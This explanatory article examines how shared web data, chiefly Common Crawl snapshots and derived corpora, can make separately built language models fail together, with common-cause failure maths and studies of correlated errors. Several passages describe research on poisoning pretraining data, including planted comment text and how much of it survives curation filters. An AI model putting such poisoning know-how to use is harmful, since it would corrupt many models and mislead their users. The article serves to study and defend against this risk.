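# How corrupted web data could affect many AI models at once

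## What data do separately built language models share?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text, much of which comes from the web. Rival companies build their models separately, but they draw on overlapping parts of the web, and many start from the same free archive of it. If that shared material is flawed, for example because a government has censored the sources or someone has planted false pages, several models could go wrong together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing.

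How far such a fault could spread depends on what the models share. Two developers may use the same web page, the same saved copy of it, the same cleaned dataset, the same cleaning tool, or only the same search engine.

### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a disputed dam. Before the article can affect a model through training, a crawler has to find it. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links. The crawler that matters most to outside researchers belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives away its copies of the web.

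No crawler can fetch everything, so it needs a ranking. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the rest of the web. Each other site raises the score by one divided by the number of links needed to get from one to the other. The crawler will therefore visit a newspaper more if many sites link to it, whether or not its reporting is accurate. It also saves only a page's raw code and doesn't run its scripts. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the archive had no article text from several sites that load their articles by script.

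The fetched pages go into a web snapshot, a dated copy that anyone can download. Most of a snapshot is not prose. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists that month's release at about 85 tebibytes as compressed raw pages and under 6 as plain text.

Turning raw pages into training text is called curation, and it removes far more than it keeps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran pages through the steps behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI:

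- Text extraction strips out menus and other furniture and leaves the words.
- Simple rules then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, along with pages from blocklisted addresses.
- Language detection keeps a page only if a small classifier puts the probability that it is English above 0.65. The page must also contain at least two very common English words.
- A quality filter scores what remains and discards everything below a threshold that varies with the topic.
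- Deduplication removes repeated documents.

All the pages in this test had comment sections, and the researchers replaced the comments with their own text. Of the pages whose inserted text survived extraction, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language step, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. About 5.5% therefore passed all three steps, compared with 7.2% when the original comments were left in place. These rates apply to one kind of page and one pipeline, but heavy losses are normal. Ostendorff (2026), writing from inside Common Crawl, notes in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that developers later discard most crawled pages as low quality.

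Deduplication made no difference in that test, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than half of the documents in data mixes such as the Pile and RedPajama have at least one duplicate.

If the dam article survives these steps, the developer mixes it with other material (books, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia) in chosen proportions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on the article slightly changes the numbers inside the model. Post-training, a later and much smaller stage, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

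Many assistants can also look up web pages while they respond, which is called retrieval. An assistant that searches for the dam may read the article and use it in its answer, even if no crawler ever saved it for training.

### Where two developers' data can overlap

The loosest form of sharing is the use of the same live pages, which no developer who trains on the web can avoid entirely. Two developers may each crawl the same newspaper's site on different days and clean the text with different tools. A lasting fault still reaches both developers. If a censor kept a critical article from ever appearing, neither crawler will find it. A false paragraph that was online for only an hour will probably reach one developer or neither.

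A shared snapshot removes differences in timing, because everyone who downloads it gets each page as it stood at one moment, including any error that a newspaper corrected the next morning. Common Crawl provides such snapshots on a large scale. Paris and colleagues report that its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed, gathered between 7 and 20 August. Releases appear about once a month and have shrunk a little, from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025, by Common Crawl's own count. The whole archive now exceeds 10 pebibytes and, according to Common Crawl, 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* estimates that the archive's text probably exceeds 100 trillion tokens, with English usually making up nearly half of a month's crawl.

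Models trained on different monthly releases of Common Crawl can still draw on many of the same web addresses. In the August release, 0.7 billion addresses were new to Common Crawl. The rest, about two thirds, had appeared in earlier crawls, although the text at those addresses may have changed since.

Open training corpora depend almost completely on the Common Crawl archive. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, and 100% of those in both DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open corpora. Wikipedia, by comparison, supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. These figures count documents before the developer mixes the sources for training. A developer can repeat a small trusted source several times and use only part of a large one, so Common Crawl may not make up 97% of a model's training data.

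Two developers share more when they use the same derived corpus, a dataset that someone has already made by cleaning snapshots. They inherit the same surviving pages and the same curation mistakes. Google made C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and cleaned it using lists of blocked domains and offensive words, so everyone who trains on C4 gets pages from that one moment, filtered by those lists. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that most developers used a filtered version of Common Crawl that someone else had published.

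The corpora also draw on one another. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai corpus, combines raw Common Crawl snapshots from 2018 to 2023 with the Thai part of FineWeb2, which itself comes from Common Crawl, so its builders had to remove the text that appeared in both. Meta used two differently filtered versions of Common Crawl for its first Llama model because it believed that variety in processing improves performance. A list of sources would count two in each case, although both come from Common Crawl.

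Developers can share a filter without sharing any data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes how the builders of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, made their filter. A large language model scored half a million snippets for educational quality, and the builders then trained a much cheaper model to extend those scores to hundreds of millions more. A developer who runs the cheaper model over a private crawl applies the first model's standard of educational quality, so the kinds of text that the first model scores too low are filtered out there too.

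Different filters can also select very different corpora from the same snapshot. Ostendorff scored about three million documents from an early 2024 crawl with ten classifiers. DCLM's classifier gave a median score of 0.29 to hosts in languages other than English and 0.0005 to English hosts. The quality classifier from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's corpus, favored English hosts, with a median of 0.49 against 0.37 for other languages. Both classifiers were trained on English text, so their scores for other languages may be partly accidental. Still, a fault in the snapshot could pass one filter and fail the other, so the fact that two models both use Common Crawl is weaker evidence of shared training text than it might seem.

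Finally, separately built models can share a search index, the catalogue of pages that a search engine consults. Two assistants that query the same engine can read the same bad page today even if their training data had nothing in common. Bad data can spread quickly this way, and a fix can be quick too. According to DFRLab, an operator can block an offending site when the assistant answers, but removing the site's influence from a trained model requires retraining.

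This overlap is avoidable, except where datasets draw on the same live web pages. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large multilingual dataset built from openly licensed and public-domain material. It compares the dataset with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb and reports that fewer than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names matched.

### How many models use it, and what developers disclose

The best count is Baack's, but it is getting old. He reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64%) had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl in pretraining. The true number could be higher, because the developers of some of the most popular models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, had published nothing about their training data. Common Crawl still displays the 64% on its website in 2026, as a headline figure with no date.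 Most models of that generation are no longer in use, so the figure is weak evidence of how many current models were trained on Common Crawl.

A European Union rule now provides some direct evidence about current commercial models by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it began releasing in September 2026, states that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 contain the same sentence. These summaries show that a leading commercial developer shares Common Crawl as a source with the open corpora, but the size of the overlap is unknown.

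The training-data summaries under the EU AI Act can't settle what data separately built models share. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers should list all large public datasets, name their crawlers, give the period of collection and describe what they scraped. But they report quantities only in broad bands. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so GPT-5.5 is in the same band as SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Providers tick which kinds of source they used but need not say how much of each they used, and no one audits their answers.

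Many providers also omit information that the template requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AIAL, reported that most providers name Common Crawl but not the release they used. An outsider would need the release date to look up which pages a model could have seen. No provider had listed the websites it crawls. A more recent AIAL tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and names 46 models that still lack one. AIAL grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 gets D+ for both. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets A and A+, so it is possible to write a good summary with the template.

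Developers can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, without disclosing its training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. For 27 of them, developers had released weights but little else. The documentation for 23 of those 27 gave the size of the corpus, but only one met the criterion for naming its public datasets, and none met the criterion for describing which domains the text came from. Disclosure has also declined within some model families. Meta gave named sources and sampling proportions for the first Llama but nothing equivalent for Llama 2 or 3.1, and DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over six entries. A failed criterion means that the documentation was insufficient, but partial information may still exist.

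The rest of a commercial mixture is known only by category. Leading developers run their own crawlers, license text from publishers and other partners, and collect data from users and paid trainers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists public, partner, user and trainer data in a single sentence, and its California disclosure adds synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. These sources could make developers' data less alike, for example when only one company holds a licence. But two private crawlers that visit the same popular sites would add little difference, and synthetic text can repeat web content. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite documents containing planted claims about companies and products, the rewrites preserved the meaning of roughly two thirds of the claims.

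Researchers must therefore infer how much training data any two leading models share from the EU summaries, the older count, the open corpora they can inspect, and the text the models reproduce. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes how political scientists who could not see the training data of commercial models prompted the models to reproduce phrases from Chinese state-coordinated news. A match is good evidence that a model was trained on a text, but it does not show whether the text came through Common Crawl, the developer's own crawler, or a copy on another site.

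## How does shared data make models fail together?

As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each build a model that gets a certain kind of question wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five models get the same question wrong is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion, which is so small that nobody would see it happen in practice.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from one faulty source that all five developers used. The source makes all five models wrong on 0.2% of questions. On the remaining questions, the models err independently, each a little under 2% of the time, and almost never all at once. All five therefore fail together on about one question in 500. That is roughly 600,000 times the independent figure, although each model is exactly as accurate as before. The average number of wrong models per question is still 0.1, but all five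 models now make some of their errors on the same questions.

Improving each model separately doesn't fix this. If every developer halves the errors that don't come from the shared source, each model's error rate falls from 2% to 1.1%, but all five still fail together on one question in 500. Adding a sixth model that relies on the same source barely lowers that rate.

Engineers have worried about this for decades because they often install spare components to make a system safer. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. A common shortcut is the beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from the same cause. The tenth in the example is a beta factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites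 an earlier review that claimed some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. Those values come from hardware, so a tenth is only an illustration for language models.

The same review considered a system that works as long as at least two of its three components work, and that must fail less than 0.1% of the time. If the components fail independently, each can fail up to 1.8% of the time. If they share realistic common causes of failure, the limit is about 0.5%. A designer who wrongly assumed independence could therefore accept components that fail more than three times too often.

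### How many independent models is that?

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent models would be as useful as the ones you have. Take n models whose errors all have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. The average of the n errors then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent models it would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

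m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The last column of the table shows the chance that a second model is wrong when the first one is, using the same invented error rate of 2%. If both models have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that chance is p + ρ(1 − p).

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number, 5 models | Effective number, 20 models | Upper limit for any number of models | Second model also wrong |
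| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 80% |

The effective number of independent models never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, however many models you add. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

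A second opinion loses value in the same way. Someone who checks one model's yes-or-no answer against another model will catch 98% of the first model's errors if the two are independent, but only about half of them at a correlation of 0.5. Open-ended questions add a further problem. Independent mistakes usually produce different wrong answers, and the mismatch warns the user that something is off. Two models that have learned the same false claim will give the same wrong answer, so their agreement looks like confirmation. This is a live concern: on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third by chance. (That 60% is not a value of ρ, which also depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question.)

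Shared errors also make majority votes less reliable. Suppose the five models, each wrong once in 50 questions, vote on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 13,000 questions. If a tenth of each model's errors come from the shared source, the majority is wrong about once in 490. That is still better than a single model, but adding more models can't reduce the error rate below once in 500, because the shared errors affect every model.

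The effective number can also understate the risk that all the models fail together. In the five-model example, ρ is just under 0.1, so the formula gives about 3.6 independent models. That many independent models would all fail together less than once in a million questions, but the five models do so once in 500. The formula measures how much averaging reduces ordinary error. The risk that every model fails at once depends much more on the size of the common cause.

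### Why separate development isn't enough

Models from separate companies, with separate staff and code, may still make the same errors. Software engineers once had several teams write the same program without talking to each other, hoping that a fault in one version would not appear in the rest. Littlewood describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 such versions, in which many versions shared a fault in several cases.

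Littlewood explains why with two emergency cooling pumps that each fail 10% of the times they are needed. If the risk is the same under all conditions, both pumps fail together 1% of the time. But if a tenth of all conditions disable every pump of that type, and the rest disable none, both fail together 10% of the time and the second pump adds no protection. For two components of the same type, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across conditions.

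In software, inputs play the role of conditions. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, such as the readings an aircraft's control program receives during a landing in severe wind shear. Even teams that never meet tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs.

Language models can make correlated errors without sharing any data, simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that measured correlations shrank a great deal, and sometimes reversed, once they accounted for question difficulty. The reason for the correlation matters little to a user who wants a second opinion, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes to reduce the correlation by changing the data.

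*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which models trained on one dataset can all get the same case wrong. Sometimes the failure comes from randomness in training. Retraining with a different random start may then produce a model that gets the case right, so several models are safer than one. At other times the data lack the information any model would need to get the case right, and training more models on the same data doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues conclude that redundancy in such cases "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams". Their proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, such as those that screen loan applicants, but the argument about missing information doesn't seem to depend on that.

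Shared data can make models fail together when, for example, a small group of people happens to be absent from the training sample. A larger sample makes this less likely. If a topic accounts for one page in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 pages will miss it 37% of the time, while a sample of 50,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if a censor has kept the pages off the web altogether.

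### What a bad page needs in order to reach many models

A false or slanted page can mislead many models through training only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is in a layer that several developers use, such as a web snapshot or a derived corpus.
- It survives each developer's curation, which discards most pages.
- Each model learns the claim. A model may meet it too rarely, or meet too many pages that contradict it.
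- The effect outlasts post-training, which can teach a model to answer differently or to decline.
- The claim comes up in use. A falsehood about a dam does no harm in a conversation about cooking.

Multiplying the chances for these steps gives the risk to one model, but not the risk to several. Suppose that a page is already in a shared snapshot and has an even chance of getting through each of the four remaining steps (again, an invented figure). Its chance of affecting any given model is then 1 in 16. If the steps turn out independently for five developers, the chance that the page affects all five models is about 1 in a million. If the steps turn out the same way for all five, that chance is 1 in 16. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, depending on how alike the developers' methods are. Developers who download the same derived corpus share a single round of curation, so that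 step turns out the same way for all of them.

Two kinds of fault can affect models without most of these steps. Filters can't restore text that censorship has kept off the web, and a bad page that assistants find by searching can affect their answers even if it was never in the training data.

Curation could keep shared data from making models fail together, because developers filter the same snapshot in very different ways. Littlewood's result for two different types of component shows when this works. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between those rates across conditions. Here, each condition is a bad page, and a filter fails when it keeps that page. Suppose two filters each keep a tenth of a batch of false pages. If their choices within the batch are unrelated, 1% of the pages get into both corpora. If both filters reward the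 same polished style, they may keep the same pages, in which case 10% get into both. If one filter keeps only pages that the other rejects, no false page gets into both.

The relevant covariance is between the filters' decisions on the false pages. Two filters may agree about these pages even if they disagree about most of the web. For instance, Ostendorff's finding that two classifiers favored different languages does little to predict how they would treat a well-written false article in English.

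Filtering web data independently may not keep two models from training on the same claim if it appears on many pages. Suppose 500 pages repeat a claim, and two filters each independently keep a tenth of them. Each corpus gets about 50 of the pages, but only about five appear in both. A page-by-page comparison of the corpora would show little overlap, yet both models would train on the claim about 50 times. To prevent this shared exposure, at least one filter has to reject the pages as a class, for example by blocking the sites that carry them.

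### Why a better source for each user can be worse for everyone

Developers may rely on the same data even if doing so is risky, and a well-known economic model suggests why. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining applicant. Welfare is the total quality of the two hires.

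If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the next name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated. If the two rankings are equally accurate, then under fairly natural assumptions about their errors, the second firm can expect a better hire from a separate ranking than from the rest of the first one.

As the algorithm becomes gradually more accurate than the evaluators, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But a firm using an evaluator would do better if its rival used one too, because a less accurate rival leaves better applicants available. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they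 had both used evaluators.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. Welfare falls by about 4% in one example with three applicants. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and an accurate enough algorithm leaves everyone better off.

The incentive seems to apply to shared training data too. Common Crawl is free and very large, so a developer who gave it up would bear the loss alone, while much of the benefit would go to people who compare that developer's model with others. The assumption that everyone gets identical advice applies only in part, because models that share data still differ in many ways. Competition for the same applicant mostly doesn't apply, because any number of people can use the same correct answer, whereas two firms can't hire the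 same person. For ordinary questions, then, a more accurate shared source raises average accuracy, and the danger is that models make errors together, as in the five-model example. Kleinberg and Raghavan's mechanism fits better where people compete over what the models recommend, such as jobs or investments.

Corrupted data can also cause a different kind of error from the one Kleinberg and Raghavan model. They deliberately leave out sudden shocks, and their rankings are noisy versions of the truth. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof requires each source to be more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. Small violations of this condition do only limited damage, but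 if sources can violate it without limit, the loss has no upper bound. Random gaps in a web snapshot might leave the condition intact, but a successful propaganda campaign could make a model more likely to be wrong than right on its subject.

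## Do models from different developers make the same errors, and is shared data the cause?

Models from different developers make the same errors far more often than random guessing would produce, but it is much harder to show that shared data is the cause. Most studies compare only the models' answers, which can also look alike because of hard questions, faulty answer keys or the way researchers calculate errors. The strongest evidence of shared data is a few oddities that appear in rival companies' models, such as a nonsense phrase from badly scanned papers.

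### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the other is Stanford's HELM, which includes many commercial models. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

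| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose among the wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Both models from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Both models with the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
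| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | about +1.4 points | about +5.5 points |

The last three rows are regression estimates of how much each feature adds when the others stay the same. Sharing a company or architecture adds something, but it accounts for little of the gap. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues had no measure of shared training data, so we can't tell from the regression how much of the remainder comes from it.

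In an unusual case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Such close agreement looks more like the result of their being versions of one model than of separate models learning from similar web pages.

Mistakes in the benchmarks could explain part of the link with accuracy, which seems worrying because it suggests that models become more alike as they improve. Suppose that 3% of a test's official answers are wrong. A good model will answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. Such cases make up at most 7 or 8% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but they could make up nearly a third of the errors of a model that scores 90%. Two excellent models would then appear to share many errors on questions that both had answered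 correctly.

Kim and colleagues also examined how such agreement would affect a hiring market. They had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When the firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people.

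Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and a firm that still has a vacancy will go further down its list. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the firms did best with the latest models from several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random mix, but also more accurate. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model, because favored applicants had more offers to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out of every opportunity. So the leaderboard results are good evidence of correlated errors, but the harm depends on the setting.

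### Correlated forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts instead of test answers. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

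Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with extreme confidence, because they might have learned some of the outcomes in training. The average correlation changed only from 0.77 to 0.78, whereas he cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. He estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters (the formula for the effective number of models gives 1.2).

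Spiro then checked whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict. But they also moved toward the actual outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After Spiro controlled for that, the remaining movement toward the models' predictions was small and not statistically significant.

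This is weak evidence that the errors haven't spread, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot.

Spiro's last comparison was by topic, and he considers its result perhaps his most important. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, people and models tended to overestimate the same kinds of event, with a correlation of 0.87 across topics. He infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation rests on only five topics, and it fell to −0.28 for questions that resolved after the launch, a change that could easily be due to chance. It also has a problem that affects the main result.

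### Why forecast errors correlate without any shared data

Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 therefore has an error of −0.3 if the event happened and +0.7 if it didn't. Since the outcome of a question is the same for every model, two models' errors on that question can't have opposite signs. This alone pushes the errors of any two forecasters in the same direction.

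The effect is large. Replace two of the models with random number generators that each produce a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that half the events happen. The outcome then has a variance of 1/4 and each generator's numbers have a variance of 1/12. The two errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

which is within the range that Spiro found for three of the best language models of their day.

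Real models forecast better than that, which reduces the effect, though not by much. If two forecasters are well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and their forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is known, then the correlation between their errors is their mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. Spiro's models had mean squared errors between 0.16 and 0.18, which implies correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 if half the events happened, and 0.71 to 0.80 if 35% did. His models weren't perfectly calibrated, so these are only rough benchmarks, but they leave little of the observed correlation for shared data to explain.

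When an event that every forecaster considered unlikely happens, they all miss in the same direction. Correlated errors could therefore come from a shared falsehood or from events that were hard to predict. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another, separately for events that happened and events that didn't, would be more informative.

The same problem affects other studies that subtract a common answer. In their resume test, Kim and colleagues subtracted one human rating from every model's rating, and the errors of two average models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. A quirk in the human rating would appear in both models' errors.

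A mismatch between the question and the scoring can have a similar effect. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used models' guesses about how strongly each variable in a dataset predicts an outcome. Over 34 such guesses, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96. But the models' errors shared a component that reflected the difference between a variable's overall link with the outcome and its link after accounting for the other variables. Removing this component lowered the correlations on the real datasets, though they persisted in a test with randomized data.

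### Other reasons for the same mistakes

Hard questions make unrelated models fail together, like the conditions that disabled both of Littlewood's pumps. Even on equally hard questions, models choose some wrong answers more often than others. The random rates in the table assume that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. If one of the three wrong options on each question attracts three quarters of the mistakes, and the other two share the rest equally, two unrelated models will match 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost exactly the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct. A fairer baseline would estimate how likely a mistaken model is to choose each wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does something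 like this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match.

Some of the agreement is unrelated to the content of the questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to missing knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the answer, and it came mostly from one very small model. After Ali corrected for guessing, the remaining pattern was barely significant, and he linked it to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

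Models also have similar designs. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network, and developers use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Spiro lists similar designs, similar methods and overlapping data as possible causes of shared errors and doesn't try to separate them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined 1,418 versions of models, saved at different points in training, and found that the models went through similar phases of behavior. This held across three architectures and different training datasets, so models can develop alike without learning from identical text.

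*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty models equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than between families, so the cause seems to be something all the models share. It could still be similar training text or some property of the questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions that the researchers flagged as possibly faulty changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the answer key weren't the main reason.

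### How the baseline changes the verdict

Jo and colleagues show that how much excess agreement researchers find between models depends on how much agreement they expect. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses both to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. Agreement beyond that prediction might suggest that the models depend on one another. This adjustment for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement on the HELM leaderboard.

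Finding no clear excess agreement does not show that models err independently, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide shared errors. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training. When they analyzed only those models, the excess agreement looked like noise, because the method treated any question that all of them got wrong as hard. The excess agreement reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly.

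The same thing could happen across the whole industry. If every developer trains on a web that repeats the same falsehood, every model will get questions about it wrong, and the method will classify those questions as hard. Adjusting for difficulty may therefore hide the effect of bad data, but without the adjustment, researchers will blame shared training for errors on questions that are just difficult. Better statistics can't settle this, because Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent.

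Adjusting for difficulty doesn't always remove the agreement. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from a target on 62 tasks. In one group of models, the scores correlated at 0.90 on average, and at 0.84 after the researchers controlled for each question's mean deviation. As with the result for OpenAI's models on HELM, the adjusted correlation depends on which models are included in the mean.

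Jo and colleagues got a clearer result for the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied models, than for HELM, where they couldn't say whether the models were independent or too similar to tell. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that didn't correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor, model family or development process. The researchers conclude that at least some of the agreement there is real monoculture, meaning that the models are more alike than they should be. But models with a common origin often start from the same base model, which is a much closer link than overlapping web data.

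### A nonsense phrase in two companies' models

A strange detail that no model would produce on its own is better evidence of shared data than an ordinary wrong answer, which models can reach in many ways. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. A chemist noticed it in a paper that the journal later retracted. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that tracks problems in scientific publishing, found nearly two dozen articles containing the phrase or a close variant.

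*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two separate accidents. When someone digitized two papers from the 1950s, the software read across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English text of papers by Iranian scientists, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The link between the accidents isn't certain. Retraction Watch's *Seven years after 'noncompliance' finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) reports another suggestion, that an AI model picked up the phrase from a 1959 article and generated text containing it, which fraudulent papers then copied.

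Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions were all the nonsense phrase.

This is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on text containing the same error. Claude 3.5 was already in use in 2024, so it can't have learned the phrase from the press coverage of early 2025. The match is weaker evidence about where the companies got the text. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the "most likely vector". But GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text,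 so a difference in data isn't the only possible explanation.

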